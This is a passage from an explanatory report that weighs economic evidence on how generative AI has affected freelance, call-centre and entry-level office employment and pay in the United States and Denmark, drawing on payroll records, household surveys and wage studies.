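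These studies provide much less evidence about outsourced call centres. Siddiq and Zhang give customer service an exposure score of 0.55, well above data entry at 0.21 and bookkeeping at 0.14. They estimate that customer service freelancers would have won about 5 per cent fewer contracts than freelancers in an unexposed field, and bookkeepers about 1 per cent fewer. But these figures come from a straight line fitted through all the fields, not from results for customer service or bookkeeping themselves. The scores for office jobs are also probably too low, because they ignore software that connects a model to a firm's records.

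A company that outsources its customer service to a call centre usually signs a contract for a year or more, so it can't switch providers at once as a client on Upwork can. If the provider gives its staff an AI assistant, who gains depends on the contract. Teutloff and colleagues cite a 14 per cent increase in the issues workers resolved per hour with such a tool, which means the same number of enquiries takes about 12 per cent fewer hours. If the client pays by the hour, its bill falls immediately. If it pays per enquiry, the provider keeps the saving until the contract is renewed, when competitors with the same tool can offer a lower price.

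In both cases, the staff may lose hours long before anyone cuts their hourly pay. A chatbot has a similar effect. Suppose a provider's staff answer 100,000 enquiries a month and the client's new chatbot takes over the 40,000 simplest. If each remaining enquiry takes 25 per cent longer on average, the provider needs 25 per cent fewer hours, not 40 per cent. The near-tripling of posts for chatbot builders suggests that many clients were at least trying out chatbots.

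### How far do the results apply to employees?

Siddiq and Zhang did not test whether their findings extend to employees. They write only that a similar effect could emerge there, and that freelance markets may be especially prone to commoditisation because the work comes in separate pieces with clear results. UCLA Anderson Review, the business school's magazine, suggests that the findings do extend to employees, and mentions staffing changes at Amazon, Salesforce and JPMorgan Chase.

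Employees usually do several tasks, and an employer can't easily stop buying just one of them. A firm could in principle pay a freelancer per invoice to do an accounts-payable clerk's matching, but it would be harder to buy the clerk's knowledge of which suppliers always send their invoices late. Hui and colleagues add that employers have stronger reasons than platform clients to look for skilled people, because they expect to keep them. An employer also learns how good a worker is by watching her work, so it relies less on credentials than a client choosing between strangers.

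Employees most resemble freelancers when they apply for a job, because an employer who has never met them, like a freelancer's client, has to rely on CVs, qualifications and references. If AI makes these less useful for predicting who will do the job well, applicants may lose the advantage of a good CV before existing staff lose any pay.

Some of the lost freelance work may have gone to employees. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that novices inside firms can now do more with AI, so their employers need less outside help. A marketing assistant who writes the company's blog posts with ChatGPT has taken work from a freelancer, but her own job may be safer. Falls in freelance work therefore can't simply be scaled up to the whole workforce.

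The results probably apply best to employees whose work a firm could easily buy in pieces, such as transcribing recordings or writing standard product descriptions. These employees compete with both AI and freelancers who use ChatGPT, and their employer can compare the price of each with the cost of employing them.

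## Have exposed office jobs disappeared, and for whom?

Exposed office jobs as a whole have not disappeared, but US payroll records suggest that employers have hired fewer people aged 22 to 25 to do them since late 2022. Such cuts show up more slowly than cuts to freelance work, because employers make them by opening fewer vacancies and not replacing people who leave. Economists disagree about how far the pattern extends beyond the firms in those records and how much of it AI caused.

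### What the payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software, whose customers employ over 26 million workers. It follows the firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at any one time. The paper sorts occupations into fifths by the Eloundou exposure score and tracks employment in each fifth by age.

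Employment in these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4 per cent. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues therefore find no sign that AI has displaced workers across the economy.

Young workers did much worse. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 workers this age employed in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed fifths and 43 were in the rest. By June 2026 those numbers were 51 and 47. If the exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, they would have employed about 63 young workers. The actual number is 19 per cent lower, which is the study's headline figure.

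Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same two fifths grew by about 10 per cent. Since 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the sample, their losses barely affect the total.

The shortfall has grown from 15 per cent in July 2025, but earlier versions of the study used a different headline measure. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a 16 per cent decline after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm at once. This adjustment matters if, for example, young people in exposed jobs tend to work for firms that are shrinking anyway. The economists have since improved how they match ADP's job codes to exposure scores, and the adjusted estimates were sensitive to the change. They still point to a decline for young workers, but their precision depends on which firms the sample includes. The 19 per cent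 figure doesn't use a statistical model, so it doesn't adjust for anything else that changed.

The study's sample also has a larger share of large firms, manufacturers and exposed occupations than the US economy, and a smaller share of shops, hotels and restaurants. Its firms grew faster than average, partly because the sample excludes firms that closed before June 2026.

### Which young workers lost ground

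Employment fell more steeply for young women than for young men, which fits with women more often holding the most exposed jobs. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by about 21 per cent in the West and 13 per cent in the Northeast, but by only 7 to 9 per cent in the South and Midwest. When states are grouped by Claude use per person, the group with the highest use had the steepest fall, about 19 per cent. This would be expected if AI were responsible, although those states may differ from the others in many other ways.

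The losses extended beyond graduates and programmers. The results hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors left out computer occupations, and the estimate was only slightly smaller without technology firms. In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed ones, and this gap extended to workers up to age 30. Experience may therefore protect clerks less than it protects graduates. Young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, including those of bank tellers, office clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists.

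### Fewer hires, not more departures

In the payroll data, the difference in young workers' employment between exposed jobs and the least exposed jobs came from hiring. After 2022, the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones.

Slower hiring can shrink an occupation considerably without anyone losing a job. Suppose an office has 20 junior clerks and a quarter of them leave each year, usually for better jobs. The office needs to hire five replacements a year to stay at 20. If it hires only four, it has 19 clerks after one year and eventually settles at 16, so cutting hiring by a fifth eventually reduces the number of junior clerks by a fifth.

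A general hiring slowdown, rather than AI, may explain this. Hiring and departures have both fallen throughout the US labour market since 2022, and people who have just left college depend on hiring more than anyone. Exposed jobs often require a degree, so the slowdown could hit young people in those jobs harder. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues checked this by looking at jobs that don't require a degree and at workers aged 18 to 21. They found similar gaps in both, though the sample of 18- to 21-year-olds is small and its numbers fluctuate. They also cite research on California unemployment claims that found some signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates, so departures may matter more in some places.

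### Jobs where AI does the task

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index's split between automation and augmentation to test whether the job losses occurred where AI substitutes for workers. They compared occupations on three measures at once: how often people use Claude to automate tasks, how often they use it as a helper, and how much they use it overall.

Only automation was associated with clear employment losses among young workers. Employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on the automation measure. The gap was 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for those over 40. Use of Claude as a helper showed no detectable link to employment growth for the young, but was associated with about 2 points more growth for workers in their forties. The results were similar with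 usage data from later releases.

This is the study's best evidence that AI had something to do with the losses, because neither interest rates nor remote work should matter more in jobs where people delegate tasks to a chatbot. But the study identifies those jobs from how people use Claude, and tasks that are easy to hand to Claude may also be easy for firms to outsource or drop.

The economists then asked why young workers in particular would lose out. AI may replace codified knowledge, which new graduates have just learned from courses and textbooks, but not tacit knowledge, which comes from experience. To test this, they scored each occupation on both kinds. The codified score combined the education a job requires with O\*NET ratings for subjects and activities such as mathematics, law and analysing data. The tacit score combined required experience and on-the-job training with ratings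 for activities such as resolving conflicts and coaching others.

Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that scored high on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that scored high on tacit knowledge. When the economists compare only occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the second result holds but the first disappears, which is not surprising because education is a large part of the codified-knowledge score. The test therefore gives more support to the idea that experience protects older workers than to the idea that AI is replacing what young workers learned in college.

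### Base pay has hardly changed

Using base salaries from ADP's records, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found little difference in pay growth between more and less exposed jobs at any age. Since average pay also depends on who is left in a job, they looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, regardless of age. Starting pay for young hires showed no clear link with exposure, and for older hires it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. All these differences were small compared with the gap of about 20 points in employment.

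Base salary leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs, so employers may have cut pay that the study did not measure. Even so, the result does not fit Fan's simulations, in which a rapid shift in demand at first affects mostly pay because workers need time to change occupations. One explanation, from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, is that employers seem to find it easier to leave a post empty than to lower a salary. The other is Autor and Thompson's argument that automation raises pay when it removes easy tasks and lowers it when it removes expert ones, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

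### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues summarize the new results in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They ask whether AI is causing these changes and answer, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively." Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and any of those differences might explain what happened to young workers.

The economists tested several of these explanations with a second comparison, between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The table shows how many percentage points lower employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. Each row compares occupations that are alike in one respect.

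| Allowing for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| How many job adverts offer remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote work and degrees together | 8.0 | 5.1 |

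**Education.** Allowing for the share of graduates halves the gap in the first column and cuts it by more than two-thirds in the second. Of the four figures in the last two rows, only the 9.1 comes close to the usual standard for ruling out chance. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as pandemic disruption to their education, and exposed jobs employ a lot of graduates. Or AI may be best at the work that people learn in college, in which case allowing for education also removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the two ends of a range.

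The adjustment is also difficult because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates, which leaves no unexposed graduate jobs to compare with the exposed ones. The comparison is cleaner among jobs with few graduates, and the gap between exposed and unexposed work is clear there, so it is hard to attribute the whole gap to how graduates have fared.

Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when office staff could keep working and waiters could not. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, was about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. It has since fallen by about 30 points. About 13 points of that fall had happened by November 2022, which brought relative employment roughly back to its pre-pandemic level, and the other 17 came afterwards.

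Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that employment should have settled at its old level after the boom ended, but the decline has continued for more than three years. That is a good reply to the claim that the boom explains the whole decline. However, the decline began two years before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT cannot have started it.

The timing also makes AI a more plausible cause of the later part of the decline for young workers than of the first part. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review of the evidence by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, points out that AI models could do very little in 2022. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors added controls to an earlier version of their estimates, the decline became noticeable only in 2024, by which time AI could do much more and more firms were using it.

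The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms often cut hiring when borrowing gets more expensive. SIEPR cites two papers that find hiring in exposed occupations began to fall during those eight months. Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the figures in the first column of the table. Exposed occupations are, if anything, less sensitive to interest rates than others, because the most sensitive include construction jobs.

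The payroll economists admit that the measure of sensitivity is imperfect. It is based on changes in interest rates before 2020 and mainly captures effects on industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected offices. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening after interest rates stopped rising and then fell. Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau, who used government records, attributed up to a quarter of the decline in young workers' employment in exposed industries to monetary policy.

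New employees learn partly by sitting near experienced ones, so an office that has gone remote may gain less from hiring them. Using online professional profiles and job adverts, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and his colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on ADP's records, exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. The two teams also defined junior workers differently, Lambert and Schindler by the seniority of the role and Brynjolfsson's team by age, so neither result refutes the other.

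Remote work can't easily explain why young people lost ground in exposed jobs that mostly stayed in the office, such as bookkeeping clerk and receptionist. It may still matter for other exposed jobs, and its effects may be linked to those of AI, because firms that moved to remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

### A smaller gap in the national survey

The American Community Survey, a large annual survey of US households, shows a much smaller gap than ADP's data. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, with a margin of error from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The same comparison in ADP's data gives a gap of 13.2 points. Restricting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP data, makes almost no difference.

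The two sources part ways mainly in one group of industries:

| Industries | Gap in ADP's data | Gap in the national survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | 23.1 points less growth in exposed jobs | 21.3 points less |
| Education, health and public administration | 7.4 points less | 24.5 points more |
| All industries | 13.2 points less | 2.2 points less |

Some of the difference may come from the survey's method. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration in 2024, which changed the weight it gives each respondent, and it advises against comparing totals across the two years. Without these weights, the overall gap in the survey grows to 4.7 points, still only about a third of ADP's figure.

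The agreement in professional services, information and finance matters because many of the office jobs at issue are in those industries. A young person looking for an office job in a bank or an accounting firm probably faces much the same market as the payroll data describe. But exposed jobs in hospitals, schools and government seem to have grown, and some young people may have moved there or to small firms, which the payroll sample does not cover well. The payroll economists warn against assuming that the effect is the same size across the whole economy.

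### Studies that find little

Studies of whole occupations, with workers of all ages, mostly find that AI has had no clear effect on employment. SIEPR reports that unemployment among the most exposed fifth of US workers has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022, slightly less than the 0.85 points among the least exposed. Job adverts for software developers, who are among the most exposed workers, have grown faster over the past year than those for other occupations. One study found that employment at firms that bought AI services grew by 10 per cent over the next two years. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5 per cent of firms reported any effect of AI on employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

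None of this evidence is well suited to detecting young people who were never hired. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked in an office does not count towards unemployment in any office occupation. Firms that buy a lot of AI may have been growing anyway. A manager who never opened a vacancy may not think of that as an effect of AI on employment.

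A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard is harder to dismiss because it links workers' own use of AI to their employment records. They found that AI changed people's tasks but not their employment or hours. Employment has also weakened among young Danes in exposed jobs, but no more so in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI. If AI were the main cause, one would expect larger losses in those workplaces.

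Even a careful study can miss a small effect. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculated how many job losses the studies with no clear result could have missed. They started with workers' own reports. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, US workers spent 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their hours using AI and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their hours, or a little over a third of an hour for each hour of use.

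If people in an occupation spend a tenth of their time using AI and save 0.36 hours per hour of use, the same work needs about 3.6 per cent less labour. If employers turned all of that saving into job cuts, employment would fall by the same percentage compared with an occupation that does not use AI. Meng and Chen re-estimated a well-known comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale University, which had found no clear effect, and calculated that its margin of error allows a fall of up to about 3.9 per cent. For a similar comparison by Chandar, who also worked on the payroll study, they calculated a maximum fall of 4.5 per cent, while turning all the saved time into job cuts would mean a fall of 3.5 per cent. Both results are therefore compatible with no lost jobs, and also with employers having cut an hour of paid work for every hour AI saved.

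These calculations assume that people use AI in proportion to an occupation's observed exposure. Actual use seems to vary much less between groups of occupations, though the estimate is rough. If so, the exposed and unexposed groups are more alike than the studies assume, and the studies' results are even less informative. Meng and Chen also chose some of their methods after seeing the results, so the exact limits are less reliable than the general point.

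They ran the same test on 686 occupations in official employment statistics from 2022 to 2025. Within the same broad job family, employment grew 0.7 per cent less for each standard deviation of exposure, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error would have to be less than half as wide to show whether firms had turned all the saved time into job cuts. Comparing all occupations gives a clearer decline of 2.7 per cent, but exposed occupations also seem to have grown more slowly between 2016 and 2019, when generative AI can't have been the reason.

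A small fall in total employment can be a large one for young workers. Suppose an office has 100 employees, nine of them aged 22 to 25. If AI saves 2 per cent of everyone's time and the manager responds by hiring two fewer juniors, total employment falls by 2 per cent, but employment of young workers falls by 22 per cent. The studies of whole occupations would probably miss a 2 per cent fall. The null results and the payroll study therefore don't contradict each other, although this example doesn't show that employers have behaved this way.

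The time savings are a limited guide to how much displacement is possible, because they are reported by employees who use AI. If a company's chatbot answers customers with no employee involved, nobody reports saving time.

Esposito and Zhang argue that early payroll data exaggerate displacement because they record cuts at existing firms promptly but jobs at new firms late. The payroll study's main sample contains only established firms. Its results are similar when it includes firms that joined or left ADP, but few firms in the sample have fewer than ten employees, so a start-up with five would probably not appear. Esposito and Zhang also examined the jobs that US workplaces created and cut up to the first quarter of 2026, and found no link with exposure to language models. Their model predicts this when AI spreads gradually, but they acknowledge that the figures would look the same if AI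 had no effect on jobs.

### The same pattern after earlier recessions

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested the payroll study's main finding on two public sources. For each source, they calculated the difference between the change in young workers' employment in exposed jobs and the change in other jobs, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. This removes the effect of anything that influenced exposed jobs equally at all ages.

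In the Census Bureau's administrative records from 21 states, which classify jobs by industry, the relative decline for workers aged 22 to 24 was about 16 per cent by the end of 2025. Their employment fell by about 13 per cent in the exposed industries and rose by about 9 per cent in the others. In a monthly household survey that classifies jobs by occupation, the relative decline was about 12 per cent, although the number of young people in exposed jobs barely changed. The 12 per cent estimate is fragile, because it shrank to 2 per cent, which could easily be due to chance, when Meng and Chen gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

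They then applied the same classification of industries to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and the years after them. The relative decline for young workers was between 15 and 18 per cent both times, about the same as now, although today's generative AI did not exist. Young workers in exposed industries seem to lose out whenever hiring is weak.

In the two recessions, exposed industries cut employment of older workers as well as young ones, but in the recent period they cut only the young, while employment of older workers held steady or grew slightly. The recent decline is also larger than in most periods without a recession. But when Meng and Chen shuffled the exposure labels among industries within the same broad sector, about 12 per cent of the shuffles produced a decline at least as large as the real one.

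Their hiring figures complicate the payroll study's account. Part of the decline arose because fewer young people who joined exposed industries were still there at the end of the quarter. But hiring of young workers in exposed industries did not fall by a larger percentage than in the comparison groups. Young workers change jobs more often than older workers, so the same percentage cut in hiring reduces their employment more. If 60 of every 100 young workers and 20 of every 100 older workers are new each year, a 10 per cent cut in hiring means six fewer young workers but only two fewer older ones. The records also don't show whether a new hire has had a job before.

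The general state of the US labour market therefore matters a lot. Job openings, hiring and layoffs barely changed between August and September 2026, and *Economic Indicators JOLTS analysis* (Gould, 2026) describes the market as steady but still hard for new entrants. If employers start hiring normally again and young people's share of exposed jobs recovers, weak hiring will look like the better explanation for the earlier fall in that share.

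### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a US labour-market research organisation, and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, it estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if employment had followed its 2005–2019 path, or about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

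That agrees with the payroll study's finding about hiring, but a shortfall against a trend can't show why it happened. The gap is about 4.5 per cent of the trend, so it would be enough for white-collar employment to have grown 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than expected since 2019. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The period counted from April 2023 also starts soon after that boom.

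The report's evidence on entry-level work shows a smaller change. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20 per cent of adverts, their share would have fallen to between 18.4 and 19.4 per cent. The total number of adverts may have fallen too, so the loss of entry-level openings could be larger than the fall in their share.

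In an earlier report from the same institute, *No Country for Young Grads*, Levanon, Sigelman and colleagues (2025) blamed AI for eliminating many junior tasks and speeding up other changes, but they also pointed to a shift to leaner staffing after the pandemic and a growing supply of graduates. The growing supply would make it harder for a graduate to find an office job even if the number of jobs stayed the same.

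*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) describes RAISE US as a non-profit with more than $500 million to spend on education and training for workers whom AI may displace, and lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its partners. Its programmes are easier to justify if many workers need new careers, while its partners are unlikely to welcome the conclusion that their products destroy jobs. Neither interest makes the 1.5 million figure wrong, but the figure measures how far white-collar employment has fallen behind an old trend, and AI could have taken far fewer jobs than that.

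## Has AI lowered pay in exposed occupations?

Pay in exposed US occupations has probably fallen behind pay in other jobs since 2022, mainly for new hires in junior posts. Economists disagree about the size of the gap and how much of it AI caused.

Figures for the whole economy can't show whether AI has lowered pay in exposed occupations. US real wages and salaries fell by 0.4 per cent in the year to June 2026, and workers' share of output outside farming dropped to 52.8 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. But pay rose unusually fast during the pandemic. Well-paid industries such as technology have also been cutting staff while hotels, restaurants and hospitals hire, which lowers average pay even if nobody's pay changes.

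### Comparing jobs in the same industry or firm

The most detailed evidence of a loss in pay comes from Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*. They used two sources of data to study US industries that employ many office workers, such as finance, information, professional services and administrative support.

One source is the official survey of employers, which gives median hourly pay for 431 occupations in 37 industries from 2018 to 2025. The other is Revelio, a company that compiles online CVs and professional profiles, with data up to June 2026. The study uses two Revelio measures of pay for new posts. Posted pay is what employers state in job adverts. Starting pay covers many more posts, but Revelio partly estimates it, using a model that combines adverts, salary websites, visa applications and a household survey with details of each job, such as the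 firm, title, location and seniority.

Azar and two co-authors scored each job with the Eloundou measure, using the tasks or job mix from before ChatGPT. They then used difference-in-differences to test whether pay grew more slowly after 2022 in jobs with higher scores. In the official data they compared occupations within the same industry and year, such as a claims clerk and a security guard in insurance. In Revelio's data they compared jobs within the same firm and year and controlled for changes in the local labour market. These comparisons remove anything that affected a whole industry or firm equally, including much of the effect of higher interest rates. They also controlled for how often adverts in each occupation had offered remote work.

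Their equation gives a number, β, that converts a difference in exposure into a difference in pay:

change in relative pay = e^(β × difference in exposure) − 1

They report the result for a move from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure, a difference of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the official data. The 2025 estimate of β, −0.083, gives a change in pay of e^(−0.083 × 0.6) − 1, or a loss of 4.9 per cent. The table applies the same formula to each year since ChatGPT's release.

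| Year | Median pay, official data | Starting pay, Revelio |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −2.2% (could be chance) | −3.9% |
| 2024 | −6.7% | −4.1% |
| 2025 | −4.9% | −7.7% |
| 2026, to June | No data yet | −10.8% |

Posted pay was 8.7 per cent lower by 2026. Pay in more and less exposed jobs had moved together in both sources before 2022, so the gap is less likely to be the continuation of an older trend.

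All of these losses are relative to pay in less exposed jobs. If real pay rose by 6 per cent in those jobs and by 0.8 per cent in the exposed ones, the formula would give a loss of 4.9 per cent, even though real pay had risen in both groups. IESE's *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* (2025), a summary from the business school where Azar and Giné teach, says that wages in exposed sectors have fallen, which the estimates do not show.

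### Junior posts lost most

By 2026, starting pay in exposed jobs had fallen behind by about 7.5 per cent for junior posts and 3.2 per cent for mid-level ones. The estimated gap for senior posts was 1.8 per cent, which could be due to chance. IESE suggests that language models are best at standardised work such as drafting, summarising and basic analysis, which firms mostly give to junior staff.

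Among people starting junior posts, those over 40 lost at least as much pay as those in their twenties. A 50-year-old who applies for a clerical post may therefore face the same pressure on pay as a graduate, even though Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the fall in employment was concentrated among the young.

The loss for each level is smaller than the 10.8 per cent for all posts together, so some of the overall loss probably comes from a change in the mix of new posts, with fewer at the better-paid levels. Azar and his colleagues checked whether the people starting exposed jobs had changed in sex, race, education or experience, and found that this explained very little. They did not make the same adjustment for the level of the post. The losses by level are the better guide for an office worker who wants to know what a given job now pays.

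### How much the estimate depends on the method

The official figures depend heavily on how the economists weight occupations. Their main estimate, an average loss of about 4.6 per cent since ChatGPT, gives extra weight to occupations that make the exposed and unexposed groups more alike in remote work and type of job. Without those weights, the average loss is little more than 1 per cent, and with a different weighting formula it is almost 7 per cent. All three estimates show a loss, but the official data alone do not establish whether it is trivial or serious.

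The timing also casts doubt on AI as the only cause. Starting pay was already 3.9 per cent behind in 2023, when AI could do much less than it can now. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases each year's figures in its official survey on about three years of responses, so roughly half of the answers behind the 2024 estimate date from before ChatGPT. A relative fall of 6.7 per cent in that year is surprisingly large if AI caused all of it.

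Something else may have affected particular occupations, such as the drop in demand for programmers after the pandemic hiring boom. To test this, Azar and his co-authors compared people in the same occupation at different firms and in different cities. Their exposure could differ because one official occupation code often covers several narrower jobs with different exposure scores. Pay still fell further behind where exposure was higher. This is a demanding test, although it relies on Revelio sorting job titles correctly into those narrower jobs.

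They also divided jobs by whether anyone in the same job, firm and city had ever listed generative AI skills in an online profile. For the same difference in exposure, the average loss of starting pay was about 7 per cent where someone had listed them and about 3 per cent where no one had. This is what one would expect if AI use lowered pay, but firms whose staff list AI skills may differ in other ways. Individual workers who listed such skills started on 8 to 9 per cent more than similar workers who did not.

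For routine office work, the most important caveat is that the results varied by industry. The largest losses were in information, followed by finance and professional services. In administrative and support services, which probably include much outsourced clerical work, the estimate was slightly positive and could easily be due to chance. Losses were also about twice as large at firms with more than 250 employees as at firms with fewer than 50.

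### Fewer chances to leave

Exposed workers also changed jobs less often. Over the same 10th-to-90th percentile gap, the share of workers leaving their employer each year fell by 3.0 percentage points, almost a fifth of its earlier level. Moves to another job within 90 days accounted for 2.8 of those points. The share who left and did not find another job in that time showed no clear change.

Azar and his colleagues see this as a sign that exposed workers have fewer good alternatives, which would let employers pay less without losing staff. To test this, they estimated how strongly departures responded to advertised pay. Employers may also raise pay because people are leaving, so to isolate the effect of pay on departures, the economists predicted each firm's pay from what it offered in other occupations. Departures became less responsive to pay after ChatGPT's release, especially in the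 most exposed jobs.

The table applies the wage-setting rule from the theory of employer power to these estimates, assuming an hour's work is worth $40. As before, m is the percentage of staff an employer would eventually lose by cutting pay by one per cent.

| | Most exposed fifth of workers | Least exposed fifth of workers |
|---|---|---|
| m before ChatGPT | 10.3 | 3.7 |
| m after ChatGPT | 5.9 | 2.7 |
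| Hourly pay before | $36.47 | $31.57 |
| Hourly pay after | $34.20 | $29.22 |
| Change in pay | −6% | −7% |

The gap between pay and the value of work widened most, by 75 per cent, for the most exposed workers, as Azar and his co-authors stress, but their gap was much smaller to begin with. In the table, employer power lowers pay by about as much for the least exposed workers as for the most exposed, so it can't explain why exposed jobs fell behind. The economists call this kind of calculation an illustration because it leaves out bargaining and differences in productivity.

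Within firms, departures fell at every age and level of seniority, but pay fell mainly in junior posts. If fewer outside options were enough to lower pay, senior staff should have lost more than they did. A fall in demand for junior work would reduce both pay and job offers, and it fits the results at least as well. Azar and his colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

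### The Apollo estimate

In July 2026, Edlich and Slok, two economists at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, reported a similar loss with a simpler method in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). They used official pay data for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on Anthropic's measure, which is based on what people use Claude for. From 2023 on, real pay in these occupations grew 6.7 percentage points less in total than in the others. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) describes this as keeping your job but making less money.

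Only 11 of the 321 occupations count as highly exposed. They include data entry keyers, customer service representatives, computer programmers and medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' dictation. With so few, one unusual occupation or a different cut-off can change the result. When Edlich and Slok moved the cut-off to 0.4, the loss was 1.9 per cent. At 0.6, it was 1.7 per cent and could be due to chance. The main result is more than three times as large as either figure, although they write that it lies between them.

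Their breakdown by type of job may explain the discrepancy. They give an estimate for blue-collar occupations, although none of the 11 highly exposed occupations is blue-collar. They could not have compared high and low exposure within that group, which suggests that they used the exposure score itself instead of the cut-off. If they did the same for the main result, the 6.7 per cent loss would apply to an occupation that went from using AI in no tasks to using it in every task. The highest score in their data is 0.75, and most are far lower.

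Edlich and Slok estimate that 5.8 million workers are in the affected occupations. Almost half are customer service representatives, whose average real pay rose by 2.6 per cent after 2022, according to the paper's list. Data entry keyers' pay rose by 3.2 per cent, compared with an average of 0.4 per cent across all 321 occupations. Employment in both jobs fell, so average pay may have risen because the lowest-paid staff left, as probably happened among bookkeepers. Computer programmers' real pay fell by 6.1 per cent and their employment by 17.2 per cent.

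Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are taking the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. The evidence that firms have not cut staff is weak. Edlich and Slok's estimate for employment is compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth. The estimate that Azar and his colleagues get from official data is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of more than a quarter to a rise of about a tenth.

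Economists raised other objections in a September 2026 CNBC report, according to 凤凰网. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, thinks AI may well reduce demand for some jobs and lower their pay, but he considers Apollo's sample too small to be convincing. He also pointed out that if AI makes software cheaper to develop, firms can spend the savings on other workers. Pay in exposed jobs would then look worse partly because pay elsewhere had risen. Technology firms also hired too many people during the pandemic, so it is hard to distinguish their later cutbacks from the effects of AI.

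Daron Acemoglu said there was still no convincing evidence that AI had significantly affected pay in any industry or group. But he expected the effect in the United States to show up eventually more in pay than in the number of jobs, because American workers change jobs easily and have a weak safety net, so many would have to accept lower-paid work. David Autor repeated the expertise model's point that exposure alone does not predict whether pay will rise or fall.

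### Danish workers who use chatbots

American studies of pay mostly infer the effect of AI from people's occupations. The Danish study that found no effect of AI use on employment also covers pay. Its latest results, in Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), use pay records up to December 2024 and a late-2024 survey of 25,000 people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including office clerks, accountants and customer support staff, at 7,000 workplaces.

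Since chatbots were introduced, users' earnings have grown no faster or slower than non-users', and the margin of error rules out an average effect of more than 2 per cent in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day, for those who said they saved more than an hour a day, and in each of the 11 occupations. Users did earn more than similar non-users, by about 9 per cent if their employer encouraged them to use chatbots and about 4 per cent if it did not, but the records show that these workers already earned more before chatbots existed.

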